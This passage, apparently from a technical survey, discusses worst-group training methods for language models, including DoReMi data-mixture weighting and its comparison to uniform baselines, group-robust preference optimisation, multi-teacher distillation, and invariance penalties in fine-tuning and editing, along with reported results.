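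When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which was not a training source. This is some evidence of a gain on a new domain, although hotel and restaurant reviews have a lot in common. But when the training data contained only reviews, topic CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ gave a perplexity about 2 points higher than ordinary training.

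### DoReMi, step by step

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses worst-group training to decide how much of each source to include in a language model's training data. Its main dataset, the Pile, has 22 sources in proportions that the dataset's creators chose by judgement.

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, in the ordinary way on the default proportions.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with GroupDRO, using excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. Average the domain weights over the whole run.
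3. Draw a new training set in those average proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

If $L_i(\theta)$ is the proxy's average loss on source $i$ and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, the second step solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\alpha\;\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\big],$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to one.

An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. The reference model has a loss of 3.0 on chat logs, which are hard to predict, and 1.0 on program code. The proxy's losses are 3.1 and 1.5. Suppose the two sources start with equal weights and the step size is 1, as in Xie and colleagues' work. One update based on the proxy's raw loss would give chat logs 83% of the weight, though the proxy is already within 0.1 of the reference model on them. An update based on excess loss would give code 60%. Xie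 and colleagues also tried choosing the hardest sources by the proxy's loss alone, or the easiest by the reference model's loss alone, and neither worked as well as using the difference.

Excess loss only approximates regret, because the reference model is not the best possible one. If the reference model learned a source badly, the proxy will seem to have little left to learn there. Xie and colleagues also set negative differences to zero for each token (a word or part of one), because GroupDRO requires non-negative losses. If the proxy is better than the reference model by 0.2 on half of a source's tokens and worse by 0.2 on the other half, the source therefore gets an excess loss of 0.1 instead of zero.

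On the Pile, DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored on average 6.5 percentage points higher across five tasks, mostly question answering, than one trained on the default mixture. It needed 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that the default model reached after 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one.

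Perplexity also fell on all 22 sources, including arXiv, even though the new mixture contained roughly 0.4 billion tokens of arXiv text instead of 11 billion. This is surprising because worst-case methods usually sacrifice some performance on the easier groups. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable or nearly random text, while extra training on the text in between helps on all sources.

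The minimax argument doesn't explain the result well, because it applies to the proxy, which is used only to set the mixture weights. The large model minimises average loss on a fixed mixture. In a convex problem, training this way on some fixed mixture would give the minimax solution, but that result doesn't cover neural networks, let alone mixture weights learned with one network and used to train another thirty times larger. A proxy with a billion parameters did worse than an ordinarily trained model of the same size on all 22 sources, yet its mixture weights still improved the 8-billion-parameter model on all of them. DoReMi seems better described as a way of finding a good mixture than as a way of guarding against poor performance on the worst source.

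The evidence on new domains is also indirect. The 22 perplexities measure performance on the training sources. The five tasks differ more from the training data, but some of them, such as TriviaQA, draw on Wikipedia, which is part of the Pile.

### Uniform sampling is hard to beat

Results on Xie and colleagues' second dataset were an early sign that the gain depends on the baseline. The baseline there weighted every source equally, and one round of DoReMi only matched it. After a second round, which used a reference model trained with the first round's weights, DoReMi matched weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

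*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found much the same when it compared several ways of choosing the mixture, using models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of sources. No existing method beat equal weights on all six. The table shows average perplexity with equal weights and the change under DoReMi and under the paper's own method, also called Aioli.

| Sources | Equal weights | DoReMi | Aioli |
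|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| GitHub, Common Crawl, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi did worse than equal weights in every combination that included code from GitHub. Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to an implicit assumption in its update that training on a source lowers the loss on that source only. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' own explanation, in which training on some sources helps with the others. Aioli estimates these effects between sources during the main training run, so it needs no extra models.

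The difference in baseline probably matters more than the metric or model size, though both of these could count against DoReMi. The comparison uses average perplexity, whereas DoReMi targets the largest excess loss, and the models are fifty times smaller than Xie and colleagues' largest. But Xie and colleagues also reported gains in average perplexity, even at 280 million parameters.

The weights also depend on choices that should matter little. In *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi gave arXiv 25% of the weight when the proxy trained for 1,000 steps and 6% when it trained for 10,000. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) tested two versions of DoReMi, labelled "proportional" and "uniform", presumably after their reference weights. At the largest training budget, the loss on mathematics problems was 1.47 for the proportional version and 2.42 for the uniform one,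 compared with 1.18 for the mixture from OLMo, an open language model. The proportional version also did worse than the OLMo mixture on three of the other four tests and about equally well on the fourth, translation.

Finer groups have not clearly helped either. *HERMES* (2026) divided the training text into 256 groups in four different ways. Using DoReMi's weights instead of equal weights lowered average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in three of the four cases and made no difference in the fourth. *HERMES* draws no general conclusion about DoReMi from these results.

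*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) adjusts the proportions during the main run, favouring whichever sources have the highest loss, and reports more efficient training than with fixed mixtures, including DoReMi's. Its accuracy comparison is less informative because models trained with two sets of DoReMi weights scored about 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

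### Groups of people who disagree

After the main training, developers often adjust a language model using people's choices between pairs of responses. If they pool the choices, the majority's preferences dominate. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that instead minimises the loss on the worst-served group.

They start from direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without building a separate model of what people like. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ the same probability before this training. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, define

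$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. It is small when training has shifted probability towards the preferred response. The robust objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h)\big],$$

where the average runs over the comparisons made by group $g$.

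Ramesh and colleagues also add the group to the prompt. Suppose that, for the same question, 90% of people prefer response A and 10% prefer B. If the model can't tell the groups apart, ordinary training gives a loss of about 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. The worst-group solution gives both a loss of 0.69 by treating A and B as equally likely to be preferred. If the prompt names the group, the model can favour A for one group and B for the other, and both losses can be close to zero. Worst-group training then only has to ensure that the model learns each group's preferences equally well. However, someone has to supply the group whenever the model is used, which GroupDRO doesn't require for its bird pictures.

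The algorithm closely follows GroupDRO, except that it samples groups in proportion to their size and scales up the updates for small groups. When training changes only the final layer, the loss is convex, so the algorithm has the same kind of convergence guarantee as GroupDRO.

In simulations with two groups, the method's advantage over reweighting by group size was largest when the groups also differed in how hard their preferences were to learn. Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated a country's most common answer as the preferred response and another option chosen at random as the rejected one. Over five runs, a version with a squared loss had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst country than the same training without group weights. It achieved this by giving more weight to two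 countries where the model was already weak. If the groups follow the order above, these were Egypt and Japan, so one of the hardest groups also had the most data, and reweighting by size would not have helped it.

This is a gain on the worst training group, since the test used the same five countries. The method also treats each country as having one opinion, so someone who disagrees with most people in their country is no better off. Ramesh and colleagues add that the method has little advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty, and they offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance.

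### One student and three teachers

Researchers have also applied worst-group training to reasoning tasks. Developers can train separate expert models by reinforcement learning, then use them as teachers to combine their skills in one smaller student model. Chen, Lin and colleagues experimented with teachers for mathematics, code and instructions. The student wrote its own answers, and the relevant teacher scored each token by how closely the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. The student then learned from these scores as rewards, as in reinforcement learning. In this experiment, noise distorted GroupDRO's weights.

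The teachers' scores are on different scales, so the domain with the largest raw loss need not be the one in trouble. With raw losses, GroupDRO ended up giving code all the weight. Chen, Lin and colleagues therefore measure how far each domain has slipped back from its own best level. If $\ell_d$ is the current smoothed loss in domain $d$ and $\ell_d^*$ the lowest so far, the new weight is

$$q_d \;\propto\; p_d\,\Big(\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_d^*}\Big)^{\eta},$$

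apart from upper and lower limits. The starting share $p_d$ favours domains that still have much to learn and are improving quickly, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. This is no longer the usual worst case. A domain that has been poor from the start but never slipped back gets no extra protection.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column comes from single runs and the others are averages of three.

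| Test | Fixed mixture | Mixture based on progress | Plain GroupDRO | New method | New method without the worst-case step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 26.7 | 26.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 24.9 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 25.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 21.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 21.3 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 22.9 |
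| IFEval (instructions) | 72.4 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| IFBench (new kinds of instruction) | 21.0 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 23.0 |

Plain GroupDRO beat the fixed mixture on all six tests, and the new method did better still on five of them. The exception was IFBench, whose types of instruction were all absent from training. The new method averaged 32.9% over the six tests both with and without the worst-case step, so nearly all of its lead seems to come from handling noise more carefully. These results therefore support careful scheduling across known domains but offer little evidence that worst-case training helps on unseen ones.

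### Invariance penalties in fine-tuning and editing

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) tested invariance more directly on unfamiliar material in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. They used GPT-4.5 to rewrite reasoning problems so that the same logical structure appeared in mathematics, medicine, law and science, then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an old and fairly small model, on worked solutions.

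The method compares how the four versions of a problem would change each parameter of the model. It multiplies the average gradient for parameter $d$ by $e^{-\tau V_d}$, where $V_d$ is the variance of the four gradients and $\tau = 0.5$. Four gradients of 1 have no variance, so they leave the average unchanged. Gradients of 3, −1, 3 and −1 have the same average but a variance of 4, so about 14% of the update remains. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over four reasoning benchmarks.

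| Method | Problems like those in training | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 66.7 |
| V-REx | 75.4 | 67.3 |
| Gradient masking | 81.0 | 77.0 |

IRM and V-REx gained about 3 points on unfamiliar problems. They also did slightly better on familiar ones, whereas IRM lost accuracy on familiar data in the coloured-digit experiments and in Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments. A penalty that removes a useful shortcut should lower accuracy on familiar data, so some of the benefit here may be ordinary protection against overfitting.

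Most of the masking method's lead comes from the training data. On one benchmark, accuracy on unfamiliar problems was 65.8% after training on a single subject, 75.1% after training on all four with plain averaging, and 79.4% with the mask. Even plain averaging on the rewritten problems beat IRM, which reached 69.1%. Cheng and colleagues also show that a test of unseen domains can easily overstate accuracy. When they let versions of the same original problem appear in both training and test data, accuracy rose to 89.2%, because the training data already contained the same logical structure in another subject.

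Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a method related to IRM to correct single facts in models that take images and text (*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*). A correction should carry over to rephrased questions and leave unrelated answers unchanged. They state their goal as minimising the worst-case risk over all possible prompts, but in training they minimise an average risk plus a penalty on its sensitivity to changes in the final classifier. The average risk includes a term that brings the model's internal representations of original and rephrased prompts closer together.

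Adding the whole framework to UniKE, an existing editing method, raised accuracy on rephrased questions about images from 87.2% to 89.3% after one correction, and from 76.6% to 81.3% after ten in a row. The gain after one correction depends on the term for rephrased prompts, since accuracy was 86.6%, slightly below UniKE alone, when Su and colleagues removed that term and kept the invariance penalty. The framework's effects were more mixed with other editing methods. For one combination of model and editing method, the share of unrelated image questions whose answers stayed the same rose from 52.2% to 62.1%, but accuracy on rephrased questions fell from 100% to 97.5%. For another, the share of unchanged answers fell from 94.2% to 91.8%, and memory use more than doubled. Su and colleagues also took rephrased prompts from the benchmark's training data, so these tests cover new wordings of a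 familiar kind, which is a much smaller change than a new domain.
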